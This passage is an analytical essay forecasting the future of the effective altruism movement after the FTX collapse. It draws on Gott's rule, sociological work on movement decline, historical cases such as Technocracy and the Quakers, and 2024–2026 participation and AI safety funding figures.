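Someone who distrusts all of these studies could try to forecast how long the movement will last from its age alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for doing this in 1993. It assumes that the moment of observation is not special, so an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime. There is then a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that lifetime, between the 25% and 75% marks.

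Effective altruism is 17 years old, counting from 2009. If a fraction r of its life has passed, it has 17 × (1 − r) ÷ r years left.

- If r is 75%, it has 17 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 years left, or about 6.
- If r is 25%, it has 17 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 years left, or 51.
- For a 95% interval, r runs from 97.5% down to 2.5%, which gives between about 5 months and 663 years.

The rule gives a 50% chance that effective altruism will last between 6 and 51 more years. The interval is wide because the rule uses only the movement's age, so it would give the same answer for a 17-year-old company, religion or cat. It would give the cat a 50% chance of living at least another 17 years, which is far too high given how long cats live. The rule is only reasonable when nothing else is known, and a lot is known about effective altruism, including who funds it and what happened in 2022.

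The rule also assumes that people wonder how long a movement will last at random times, which is doubtful. They start asking when the movement is in trouble, as many did after FTX collapsed, and it may then be nearer to its end than the rule assumes. The forecast also depends on the choice of starting date. Effective altruists have treated AI as an official priority only since about 2016, so the rule gives that priority a 50% interval of roughly 3 to 30 more years.

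Gott's rule also implies that the risk of ending always falls with age. The chance of ending in the next year is about 5.6% at age 17 and about 2% at age 50. This agrees with the liability of newness, but real organizations don't always follow this pattern. *Paradise Lost* (2009), a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, found strong evidence that communes matured as they got older but also that they eventually suffered from old age. Edwards and Marullo's adolescent peace groups don't fit a steady fall either.

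### Several directions

Zald and Ash wrote their 1966 article against Max Weber and Robert Michels's prediction that a small elite must end up in control of an organization. The argument began in a class that Zald taught in 1963 and Ash (later Garner) took as a graduate student. Garner and Zald recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty* (2012) that the class discussed how an organization could vanish, decline, grow, split, merge with another, become more radical or become more democratic, depending on its circumstances.

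The resulting article gives conditions for some of these paths. An organization with a specific goal is more likely to vanish after success than one with broad goals. An organization that asks little of its members tends to fade faster than one that demands a lot. Weber and Michels's prediction holds best for a "becalmed" movement, which has found a secure place in society but has no prospect of winning soon. These predictions are testable, but they are conditional, so a forecaster first has to know what will happen to the movement's goals, members and surroundings.

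The conditions give a mixed forecast for effective altruism. Its lifelong pledge should help it keep its most committed members, but people can read the forum or attend a talk without committing to anything. A forecaster could therefore expect casual members to leave and pledgers to stay. Support for AI safety might then remain strong, since it depends mostly on donors and professionals.

Stage models can mislead about whether a shrinking movement will become more moderate or more radical. Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, found that American peace groups' account of the problem became broader and more radical as their movement shrank between 1988 and 1992, moving from a nuclear freeze between two superpowers towards global interdependence. Readers of textbooks that associate the later stages with conventional lobbying might expect a shrinking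 movement with professional organizations to become more moderate instead. The researchers think the groups were trying to keep their most committed activists, who wanted a deeper explanation than the general public did. If effective altruism's community shrank, its remaining members might likewise become more intense about AI, and the fall in numbers would then be a poor guide to how forcefully they campaigned.

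A much simpler method would have predicted the peace movement's size quite well. The directory from which Colwell drew the sample listed 8,800 groups in 1986 and 7,700 in 1987. Someone who extended that trend before the Berlin Wall fell would have correctly predicted further decline. Explaining the decline is harder. In 1992 the surviving groups said that the Persian Gulf War had affected them more than events in the former Soviet bloc, even though the end of the Cold War looks like the obvious cause in hindsight.

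### Kurzman's doubts

The sociologist Charles Kurzman has a deeper objection to forecasting. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he considers the usual explanations of the 1979 revolution, such as economic trouble and weak repression, and finds that none of them would have let anyone predict it. Many Iranians decided whether to protest by guessing how many others would. Those guesses changed from day to day, and no one could know them in advance because people didn't know what they would do themselves.

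A model that Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why this makes prediction so hard. Suppose that 100 effective altruists are thinking of dropping the name after a scandal, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must drop it first. The first person's threshold is zero, the second's is one, the third's is two, and so on up to 99. The first person leaves, which makes the second leave, and soon all 100 have gone. If the second person's threshold were two instead of one, only the first person would leave. The average threshold in the two groups is almost identical (49.5 and 49.51), so no ordinary survey would distinguish them.

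Kurzman's objection is strongest for sudden changes in mass participation and weaker for organizations with budgets and employment contracts, which can't dissolve overnight because of a change of mood. Most of effective altruism's commitment to AI safety is in such organizations, so it should be steadier than the use of the name "effective altruism". But that commitment depends on a few donors, and one donor's change of mind is also hard to predict.

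### Stage models as a list of risks

The best defense of stage models is that they can be useful without predicting dates. Christiansen suggests that movement leaders use the model to prepare for what may come next. Leaders of a young movement can see that they will need professional organizations, and leaders of an established one can watch for co-optation and failure. An AI safety group could use the model in the same way and diversify its funding before its main donor leaves. It can see that a year's reserves would be worth having without knowing the probability of losing that donor.

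Readers can also use the list to watch for warning signs, such as factions, encapsulation or the co-optation of leaders. But a warning sign is only informative if it appears more often before a decline than at other times. Suppose that 30% of movements like effective altruism decline within five years, and that serious factional fights occur in 60% of those and in 40% of the rest. Seeing such a fight should then raise the estimated chance of decline from 30% to about 39%. If fights were equally common in both groups, the estimate should stay at 30%.

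Nobody has measured these percentages for effective altruism or for a good set of similar movements. Factionalism is the best supported of the textbook signs of decline, because Gamson's study and two of the reanalyses linked it to failure. Having members inside AI companies is a weaker sign, since effective altruists had close ties to those companies while the movement was still growing. A sudden increase in members joining AI companies might mean more, if observers had decided beforehand how large an increase would count.

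## Comparable movements that suffered a scandal

To judge how often a scandal leads to lasting decline, a forecaster needs a set of movements like effective altruism that went through one. JWS (2025), in *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, tried to put such a set together. JWS, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, isn't a historian and worked from memory, web searches and suggestions from AI models. A movement had to meet four criteria:

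1. It began and grew among an academic or intellectual elite.
2. It gained influence by persuading people, without openly seeking power through elections or coups.
3. A scandal, at least partly of its own making, badly damaged its reputation.
4. It then went through a period of retrenchment and disillusionment.

JWS settled on five movements.

| Movement | What it wanted | Crisis | What followed, according to JWS |
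|---|---|---|---|
| New Atheism | Less religious influence on politics and public life | 2011: a bitter dispute over sexual harassment at its events ("Elevatorgate") | It split over social justice and faded |
| Saint-Simonianism | A society rebuilt by science and industry | 1831–32: its two leaders fell out, and a French court tried one of them, Prosper Enfantin, for offending public morality | It withered away |
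| Technocracy | Engineers in charge, and energy certificates instead of prices | January 1933: its leader, Howard Scott, gave a confused speech on national radio | Factions fought and it splintered after 1936 |
| Moral Re-Armament | Moral renewal, starting with influential people | 1936: its founder, Frank Buchman, thanked heaven for Hitler in an interview | It declined gradually from 1941 |
| Early Quakerism | Direct experience of God, without clergy | 1656: James Nayler rode into Bristol in imitation of Christ | It reorganized and grew |

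Only the Quakers recovered, and JWS admits that they fit the criteria worst, since they had a mass following and the state persecuted them. JWS concludes that effective altruism probably won't regain its former influence. JWS thinks the most likely outcome is "gradual evaporation", in which people stop using the name and the movement's organizations slowly lose money and members.

### Checking the cases

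Historical accounts suggest that some of these movements lasted much longer after their scandals than JWS implies. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, which draws on a book by the historian William Akin, agrees that Scott's speech was a disaster. Within days, members of Congress were mocking it, and Columbia University, which had backed Scott's survey of industrial energy use, cut its ties. But the technocracy clubs, which may have had a quarter of a million members in early 1933, kept growing until the Second World War. The movement's own *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott* claims that its organization grew until 1947. That source is hardly impartial, but both accounts suggest that Technocracy kept its members for years after it lost its public influence.

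The dates for Moral Re-Armament are further off. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moral Rearmament*, the movement was prominent through the 1950s and declined in the 1960s, partly because Buchman's death in 1961 left it without a leader. In March 1960 the West German chancellor, Adenauer, praised its ideology in an American newspaper (*Adenauer calls MRA World's hope*, 1960), and his government gave Buchman one of its highest honors.

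JWS also dismisses Moral Re-Armament as "hot air", which is too harsh. For A New World (2019) quotes a study by the strategist Edward Luttwak, who found that the movement ran the first organized work on Franco-German reconciliation, in 1946–48. The historian Philip Boobbyer, writing on the website of the movement's successor organization, describes how Buchman encouraged the French statesman Robert Schuman to keep working for reconciliation. Friends of the movement published both accounts, so the accounts may overstate its role, but it clearly still had access to heads of government long after the Hitler interview.

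JWS says that Saint-Simonianism left "little lasting imprint", apart from a footnote about the Suez Canal. In *Saint-Simonians*, the historian Robert Carlisle agrees that the movement's unity ended in 1832 but finds former members throughout French public life in 1848. Enfantin was an administrator of the Paris–Lyon railway, Hippolyte Carnot was briefly minister of education, and former Saint-Simonian women led the feminist press. In *A ‘priesthood of knowledge’*, Eijking adds that Saint-Simon's disciples were central to modern investment banking and to the Anglo-French trade treaty of 1860.

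The Quakers did recover, though not permanently. They kept no membership lists, so historians estimate their numbers from marriage registers. *Faith in Numbers* (Fincham, 2019) explains how John Stephenson Rowntree did this in the 1850s. The registers show 2,820 marriages in the 1670s, the peak decade, or 282 a year. Rowntree assumed one marriage a year for every 140 Quakers, which gives about 39,500 Quakers in 1680. The first census, in 1847, counted only 15,345. Fincham thinks the registers miss many marriages, partly because converts were often married already, but the rise and later fall are not in doubt. Whether the movement seems to have recovered or declined therefore depends on the year in which it is judged. Quakers were still influential after their numbers had fallen well below the peak, making up nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 committee against the slave trade.

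With these corrections, the time between a movement's crisis and its decline ranges from almost nothing to about 25 years. New Atheism began to fade almost at once, and the Saint-Simonians broke up within about a year. Technocracy kept growing for between 6 and 14 years, while Moral Re-Armament and the Quakers each declined after about 25. Counted from November 2022, the same range would put effective altruism's decline between 2023 and the late 2040s. Effective altruism has already lasted longer after its crisis than the movements that collapsed fastest, but the other cases give very little indication of when it might end.

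### Leaders, splits and lost relevance

JWS proposes three main reasons why these movements declined, one of which is dependence on a single leader. Enfantin, Scott and Buchman each discredited a whole movement, and none would give up control. JWS sees effective altruism's lack of such a leader as an advantage, but warns that its reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna's money would be dangerous if the couple cut ties with it. Buchman's case suggests that losing a central figure can do more damage than that person's scandals, since Moral Re-Armament survived the Hitler interview but not Buchman's death.

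JWS attributes the Quakers' recovery partly to their leader George Fox's willingness to decentralize control, but Fox also strengthened the center. The Quakers were in disarray over Nayler in 1656 until Fox got out of prison. He then spent years building a network of local and county meetings around a strong center in London, which made it easier to withstand persecution and control dissidents. The network carried on with little disruption after Fox died in 1691. Effective altruism's organizations can also run without any one founder, but they have much less control over members. CEA can keep someone like Bankman-Fried out of its conferences, but it can't stop him from calling himself an effective altruist.

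The second reason is that a crisis splits the movement. New Atheists fought over social justice, and the Saint-Simonians divided between Enfantin, who wanted spiritual change, and Amand Bazard, who wanted to enter politics. Effective altruists didn't form rival camps after FTX collapsed, and those who left mostly did so one at a time.

A split between causes is more likely. One reader of JWS's post argued that it makes no sense to fund health projects that pay off over decades if AI will transform the world within ten years, so supporters of global health and AI safety might be better off apart. Another replied that uncertainty justifies doing both, putting the chance of transformative AI within ten years at between 20% and 80%, and the chance that donations to global health help people at about 95%. If the two causes separated, the movement would be smaller, but its commitment to AI safety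 could survive mostly intact because AI safety already has its own organizations and grantmaking staff.

The third reason is loss of relevance. JWS uses the theological term "hamartiology", the study of sin, to mean a movement's account of what is wrong with the world. On this view, a movement fades when its account no longer explains the problems people care about. New Atheism grew while George W. Bush was courting religious conservatives, and it lost its main opponent once American politics turned to other issues.

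Atheists disagree about whether the scandal or the loss of relevance mattered more. Freethought Blogs' *Atheist movement postmortems* (2019) compares several explanations of the decline. All of them include Elevatorgate except the one that most people had stopped caring whether someone was an atheist. The biologist Jerry Coyne doesn't accept that New Atheism failed. Skeptic Ink's *Contra Coyne on New Atheism’s success* (2026) quotes his claim that it "did its job and then moved on", as the suffragists did, but argues that such a movement is still needed. New Atheism is therefore as hard to classify as Students for a Democratic Society.

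Loss of relevance is now the least worrying of the three for AI safety, because AI has become a bigger political issue since 2022. But JWS warns that if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, the AI safety wing could lose credibility, as the technocrats did when the price system didn't collapse. That danger seems less likely in late 2026 than when JWS wrote.

But Technocracy also shows that a movement can lose to a rival while its issue is at its most urgent. Scott gave his speech in the worst winter of the Depression, when at least a quarter of American workers were unemployed. People cared a great deal about the problem, but most preferred Roosevelt's answer. Effective altruism could lose its influence over AI in the same way, and JWS suggests that a broader anti-AI movement might take its place. AI safety would then depend on whether the new movement shared effective altruism's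 goals.

### One recovery in five

Even if JWS had every date right, five cases can't support a precise forecast. The usual way to show this is to find the range of true recovery rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the true rate, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value at which one or more recoveries in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.5%.

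The upper end is the value at which one recovery or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 72%.

So the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. If we exclude the Quakers as a poor match, none of the other four movements recovered, and the interval becomes 0% to 60%.

Another reader suggested a recovery that JWS had missed. The early Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals ran out of money and gave up its office, and its main staff member went to jail for its debts. It revived after the future Queen Victoria and her mother became patrons, and is now the RSPCA. Adding it makes two recoveries in six, with an interval of 4% to 78% for the recovery rate. The society is quite similar to effective altruism in one respect, since its survival depended on rich patrons.

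These intervals also assume that JWS drew its cases at random, but it didn't. JWS began by looking for movements that had risen and fallen, and its fourth criterion excludes any movement that carried on much as before after a scandal. Suppose that 100 elite movements suffer a serious scandal. Sixty carry on much as before, 40 go into decline, and 8 of those 40 recover. A researcher using JWS's criteria would include only the 40 and report a recovery rate of 20%. That would be correct for movements already in decline, but 68 of the 100 would have either avoided decline or recovered from it.

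Whether effective altruism belongs among the 40 therefore matters a lot. JWS acknowledges that the post assumes decline and doesn't argue for it. A commenter who helps run the movement's events objected that EA Global London 2025 was on track to be its largest conference ever. An organizer in the Netherlands gave more mixed figures. Completions of introductory courses there rose from 45 in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 in 2023 and 190 in 2024, while donation pledges held up well. The 2024 figure is less than half the peak but about four times the 2021 level, so whether course completions appear to be declining depends on the starting year.

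JWS also has no comparison group of movements that avoided scandal. One commenter asked an AI model for eight social movements that began at least a century ago, and concluded that none still existed, though three had largely achieved their goals. The sample is casual and the conclusion isn't quite right, since the Theosophical Society still exists. Still, if most movements disappear within a century anyway, four disappearances out of five don't show that scandals were the cause.

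### Sempere's failed movements

*Why do social movements fail* (Sempere, 2019) avoids one of these problems because Sempere chose the cases before FTX collapsed. It compares effective altruism to the Spanish Enlightenment (1750–1850), and the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism, to General Semantics (1938–2003), a program for improving human reasoning.

The Spanish reformers had plenty of organizations, but many reformers took posts under Napoleon's occupation, which was their worst mistake. After the French defeat, the restored king exiled much of the elite. Sempere's main advice is that a movement shouldn't align itself completely with one side of a political fight, in case that side loses. Some institutions from the period, including the Royal Spanish Academy and the Prado, outlived the reformers by centuries. Good research didn't guarantee influence, since a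 thorough and widely read 1795 report on farming led to nothing.

General Semantics declined after its founder, Alfred Korzybski, died and money ran short. Its two main organizations competed for the same funding, and Korzybski's most prominent successor, S. I. Hayakawa, took over one of them but then left to run a university. Sempere suspects that the training didn't work very well, and that therapists and others kept rediscovering its useful ideas, so people could learn them without General Semantics. Effective altruism faces a milder version of this problem, since people can now learn about AI risk without hearing of the movement.

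Sempere suggests about a dozen causes for two failures. They make a useful checklist, but two cases can't show which causes mattered. Sempere says that General Semantics might still be thriving if a millionaire had given it money at the right time, which would make most of the other causes irrelevant.

### When the ideas outlive the movement

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Movement collapse* defines a movement's collapse as extinction or the loss of most of its potential. The Chartists, a mass movement of British workers, became extinct, but most of their program later became law. In 1838 they drew up six demands for political reform. Ten years later they called a huge demonstration in London, but backed down when the government massed police against it, and their influence soon faded. Parliament later dropped the property requirement for its members in 1858, introduced the secret ballot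 in 1872, and gave all men the vote in 1918. It eventually adopted every demand except annual elections. JWS left Chartism out of the main study because it was a mass movement with no real scandal, and also notes that nobody can be sure how far the Chartists caused the reforms.

In a reply to readers, JWS distinguishes movements that die because the mainstream absorbs their ideas from movements that die because nobody is left to carry the ideas forward. JWS thinks the FTX scandal made the second outcome more likely for effective altruism. One commenter worried more about the first, in which AI becomes so compelling that people leave effective altruism to work on AI safety alone. That would hurt the movement and its other causes, but the AI safety field would keep most of those people.

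The Saint-Simonians are a less encouraging precedent, because their ideas survived through people who no longer acted together. Carlisle writes that by 1848 each former member had tended to pick out one part of the doctrine. Businessmen such as Enfantin worried about their railways and were uneasy with the new republic, while Carnot served in its government. Former effective altruists could likewise take opposite sides on AI regulation, each believing they were following the movement's original ideas.

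Timing also matters more for AI safety than it did for the vote. The first of the Chartists' reforms came 10 years after their movement collapsed, and the last came 70 years after. Later generations still gained the vote, but a safety rule adopted decades after a catastrophe would not undo the catastrophe.

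## Forecasts of effective altruism's end after FTX

The history of other movements gives only a very wide range for how long effective altruism might last. People have also made forecasts about effective altruism itself, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to check some of them. A forecast can be scored only if it names something observable and a date by which to look, so "effective altruism is dead" can't be scored because it names neither.

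### Two forecasts from before the crisis

On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the 'Effective Altruism' movement continue to grow through 2020?* (2018) drew 129 forecasters, whose final estimate was a 40% chance of growth. In January 2021 the site ruled that the answer was No.

The crowd's final estimate of 40% was on the right side of 50%, but its earlier forecasts were more optimistic. Metaculus scores a crowd over the whole life of a question, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. This crowd scored −31.3. When the answer is No, as it was here, a constant forecast p that the movement would grow scores 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p)), so the crowd did about as well as a constant forecast of 60%. On average, then, it wrongly expected the movement to grow.

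The answer "No" was also a poor guide to the next few years. Anyone who took it as the start of a decline would have failed to predict the boom of 2022, when FTX's money arrived and Dutch course completions surged.

Rebecca Baron tried something different in August 2019, in a post that the Effective Altruism Forum lists under movement collapse. Baron imagined that by 2024 the movement had disappeared or stopped doing useful work, and described four ways this could have happened:

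- sequestration: leaders lose touch with ordinary members, most of whom leave
- attrition: members drift away faster than new ones arrive
- dilution: newcomers who misunderstand the ideas swamp the movement
- distraction: the community stays busy but loses sight of doing good

Baron gave no probabilities for the four scenarios and said they weren't predictions. At the end of 2024 the movement still existed and funded a lot of work, so no collapse on that scale had happened. The scenarios are all gradual, whereas the FTX crisis was sudden. When the scenarios were published, a reader asked what a fraud at a major organization would do. Baron replied that a scandal around one organization or prominent person wouldn't dissolve the movement, because it had too many separate centers, but could kill the organization, reduce trust and drive some people away. This reply describes the effects of FTX's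 collapse three years later well. Baron also thought that a movement losing its members could continue work like Open Philanthropy's if it kept "a billionaire or two".

### Participation since 2022

Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that participation in CEA's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. The number of people exploring effective altruism, for example by reading its website, rose from about 47,000 to 58,000. The number CEA considers committed, which it measures mainly by attendance at EA Global, rose from 3,900 to 4,900.

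| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| People at EAGx, the regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| People at EA Summits, which are smaller events | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

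Li and colleagues count CEA's own programs, which CEA had set out to expand. Some of the growth came from CEA doing more. It held nine EA Summits in 2025 instead of three, and average attendance fell from about 136 to 122. It also moved one EA Global to New York and sent more emails about the conferences. A few of the published growth rates are too high. CEA lists 20% for EAGx, but its own counts give 13%. It lists a rise from 36 to 84 committed members in one university program as 233%, but the increase is 133%.

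In 2025, CEA more than halved the staff time it spent on the Forum, so Forum use may be the best gauge of underlying interest. That use had fallen for two years and then held steady. The community seems to have stopped shrinking, and to grow where CEA makes an effort.

It is less clear whether participation has regained its 2022 level, because CEA's comparison starts in 2024. A 25% rise only makes up for an earlier fall of 20% or less, and "moderate" declines over two years could easily add up to more than that. For example, two falls of 15% would take a program from 100 people to 72, and a 25% rise would bring it back only to 90. EA Global London 2025 was CEA's largest in-person event ever, so at least one measure has passed its 2022 peak. Dutch course completions had more than halved by 2024, so they are probably still below theirs.

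Li and colleagues also count people who took part in a CEA program within the previous three years and now hold a job CEA considers high-impact. That number rose from about 2,250 to 2,700 in 2025, and their best guess is that it grew about as fast in 2024, when attendance was falling. They don't claim that CEA caused these career changes. Still, the figures suggest that the supply of people to causes such as AI safety can keep growing for a while after recruitment drops.

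Pledges are stronger evidence of commitment than clicks or logins, because they cost the pledger money. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), 151 people took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge at CEA's conferences in 2025, and another 205 took a trial pledge. If a trial counts as a tenth of a full pledge, the total was 171.5, up 76% from 97.7 in 2024. Across all channels, Giving What We Can gained more than a thousand pledgers in the year to early 2026, 24% more than the year before.

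### Money for AI safety

AI safety funding grew much faster than the community did. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025 and nearly twice what the FTX Future Fund gave to all its causes. Other funders grew too, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and more than doubled what it directed to AI safety in 2025, to over $60 million.

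Coefficient Giving can commit money in one year that grantees spend over several. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But even if every grant made in 2026 covered three years, $1 billion would come to about $333 million a year, twice everything Coefficient Giving committed in 2024.

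Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to signs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and to its wish to prepare the field for a wave of new donors. Neither reason depends on attendance at EA Global. A forecast of 2025 AI safety grants based on the decline in participation in 2023 and 2024 would have wrongly predicted a fall.

Effective altruism's money still comes mostly from a few people, as the critics Táíwò and Stein predicted after FTX collapsed. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, they warned that unless the movement changed course it would become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". CEA still worries about relying too much on a single funder, and the $9.9 million that its Animal Welfare Fund raised in 2025, a very good year for the fund, is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's totals. It's harder to test whether this reliance makes the movement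 a playground, because that depends on whether grants follow donors' whims or the judgment of professional grantmakers. Táíwò and Stein also objected that Open Philanthropy had given $80 million to work on AI risk in 2021 but only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. If their AI category roughly matches Coefficient Giving's, AI funding in 2024 was already double the level before the crisis.

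*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) combines published grants from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. The total appeared to have fallen steadily since 2022. Jacco removed duplicates, adjusted for inflation and scaled up the incomplete figures for 2025, which for GiveWell meant doubling its grants from the first half of the year.

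Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database seemed to lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. They also noted that GiveWell expected to give $350 million that year, about $155 million more than Jacco had estimated, and that the tally left out Founders Pledge and Longview. Jacco added these sources and withdrew the conclusion that funding was declining, but warned that the new figures for 2024 and 2025 were much less comparable with those for earlier years.

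Late publication can make steady funding look like a decline. Suppose a funder gives $100 million every year and publishes half of its grants by the end of the same year, 80% by the end of the next year and all of them a year later. At the end of any year, its database will show $100 million for two years earlier, $80 million for the previous year and $50 million for the year just ended. One reader calculated from Jacco's first tally that longtermist grants were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Some of the fall in the tally was probably real, since the Future Fund no longer existed, but the tally couldn't show how much was due to late publication.

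### Predictions of death

Much of the press coverage in November 2022 criticized effective altruism without making a definite forecast. Le Grand and Roberts (2022) noted with some surprise that the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange had led to so much criticism of a charitable movement. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted a New York magazine article calling effective altruism "in crisis", which was true but implied nothing about 2025. Axios did make a checkable claim, correctly stating that Bankman-Fried's money had dried up forever.

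Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports effective altruism, thought many journalists were predicting its death, and replied in *Mantic Monday* (2022), "Not going to happen." Alexander argued that journalists don't understand people who act for reasons other than publicity, and that committed effective altruists would carry on even if everyone else in the movement were discredited. Alexander also expected funding to stay above its 2021 level, even if small donors couldn't replace the FTX money. A reader of JWS's post later recalled a calculation that funding in 2023 and 2024 was higher than in any year except 2022, which would make Alexander right about funding too.

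The conviction Alexander describes explains why people kept pledging and attending conferences, but AI safety organizations could still pay their staff because of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who isn't an effective altruist, also answered no in *Is the EA movement dead?* (2022). Cowen thought the movement's main asset was the talented young people it attracted, who hadn't come for the money. Intellectual movements can also be influential with little money, as Jeremy Bentham's followers were. In any case, Open Philanthropy had spent over $400 million in 2021, which Cowen considered plenty.

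Samo Burja, an analyst who studies institutions, made a more detailed forecast, which peterhartree (2022), in *Samo Burja*, excerpted for the Forum. It had several parts, which fared differently:

- Effective altruist institutions were in little danger of collapse. This was right about the main ones: CEA, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy all survived.
- Even if everything that FTX had funded disappeared, the movement would be no worse off financially than in 2019. This also held up well, and for AI safety it was far too cautious.
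- The scandal would probably fade from public discussion within months. This was wrong. Critics were still linking the movement to Bankman-Fried three years later.
- The movement would lose moral authority and intellectual legitimacy. This is plausible, but one commenter objected that such terms are too fuzzy to test.

A second round of predictions came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within days. Some of the board's members had ties to effective altruism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, said on the *All-In* podcast that the board's failure would "put the nail in the coffin of the EA movement". Sacks didn't say when this would happen or how to measure it, but presumably meant that the movement would stop mattering in technology and philanthropy.

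Two years later, Sacks was advising President Trump and described effective altruists as very powerful. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and, according to Fortune, traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks had political reasons to exaggerate the movement's strength in 2025, and a critic in 2023 had reasons to exaggerate its weakness, so Coefficient Giving's $351 million is better evidence that the prediction failed.

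In March 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar published an essay in Wired called "The Deaths of Effective Altruism". *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes its subtitle, which calls for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". That is a judgment about whether the movement deserves to survive, not a forecast of whether it will, so attendance figures can't refute it. Arden (2024) shared the essay on LessWrong, where one reader agreed with it that much of GiveWell's evidence is weak. If the essay had persuaded many donors of this, GiveWell's funding should have fallen. Jacco's revised tally suggests that it held steady, although it didn't grow as fast as the movement's funding overall.

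Optimists' forecasts were just as hard to score. About a year after FTX's collapse, a writer in Alliance magazine suggested that the movement "may prove more resilient and perhaps emerge stronger", but only if it showed deep humility. If the movement did badly, the writer could attribute that to too little humility.

### A split, and the loss of the name

In the play-money market *Will effective altruism splinter in 2024?*, Manifold Markets users put the chance at 12% that frustrated supporters of the movement's original charitable aims would found a new one by the end of that year. To count, the new movement needed a different name, a focus on charitable giving and at least 100 members. It also had to disavow longtermism and reject the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's most extreme views.

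The question was testable, but its five conditions excluded most of what people would ordinarily call a split. If each condition had a 70% chance of being true given the others, all five would have only a 17% chance. Neither JWS in 2025 nor other critics in 2026 describe such a breakaway group. JWS mentions that Rutger Bregman, a Dutch writer who runs a similar project called Moral Ambition, was trying hard to distance it from effective altruism's reputation. That wouldn't have met the market's conditions, because Bregman could do it without any effective altruists leaving.

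Predictions that people would drop the name have done better than predictions that the movement would die. Cowen made the earliest in November 2022, suggesting that the next billionaires might "choose a different set of labels". JWS made the fullest in May 2025, forecasting "gradual evaporation". The movement's institutions have survived so far, as JWS expected, but participation and money have grown instead of shrinking. Eighteen months is a short time to test a forecast of gradual decline, and JWS set no date by which the losses should appear.

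The evidence about the name itself is plentiful but mostly anecdotal. JWS admits to keeping a distance from the movement too. hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, writes that many people whose careers effective altruism shaped now call themselves "EA-adjacent" or have dropped the label entirely. hbesceli worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from 2016 to 2021 and again until March 2026, and knows no long-standing member who still belongs to a local group. CEA has reason to play this down, but it reports that damage to the movement's name makes some applicants for communications jobs nervous. Coefficient Giving's announcement of its $1 billion year doesn't use the words "effective altruism", although it describes the problems the organization works on as "neglected". The omission fits JWS's prediction that people would stop describing their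 work in the movement's terms, but it would be stronger evidence if the organization had used the name often before 2022.

hbesceli also says that effective altruism is dying, but means that members no longer treat how to do the most good as an open question. Growth can't disprove that kind of death, and hbesceli thinks that CEA's pursuit of growth is part of the cause. Several long-standing members disagreed in the replies. Arden Koehler thought that the movement had been through a fallow period after FTX and had recovered, and that veterans still worked on its causes even if they posted less. Tristan Katz said that the long-time members he knew still used the name. Another reader cited the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but older members were less satisfied than newer ones. A survey like this misses most of the people who have left, so it probably understates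 how many have dropped the name.

CEA and hbesceli could both be right. Suppose 1,000 people call themselves effective altruists, and in one year 150 veterans drop the name while 400 newcomers adopt it. The total rises by 25% to 1,250, but anyone who has been around for ten years sees friends leaving. To find out whether veterans who drop the name also give up AI safety work, researchers would need to ask the same people every year what they call themselves and what they work on.

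## How organizations carry a movement through bad years

A movement can lose many of its members and keep working if its organizations survive. Sociologists have described two ways this can happen. Paid staff may carry on the routine work after volunteers lose interest, or a small group of devoted members may keep the movement's goals alive until more people share them. Effective altruism depends more on funders if paid staff kept it going after FTX collapsed than if devoted members did, because devoted members rely mostly on each other.

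### The case against organization

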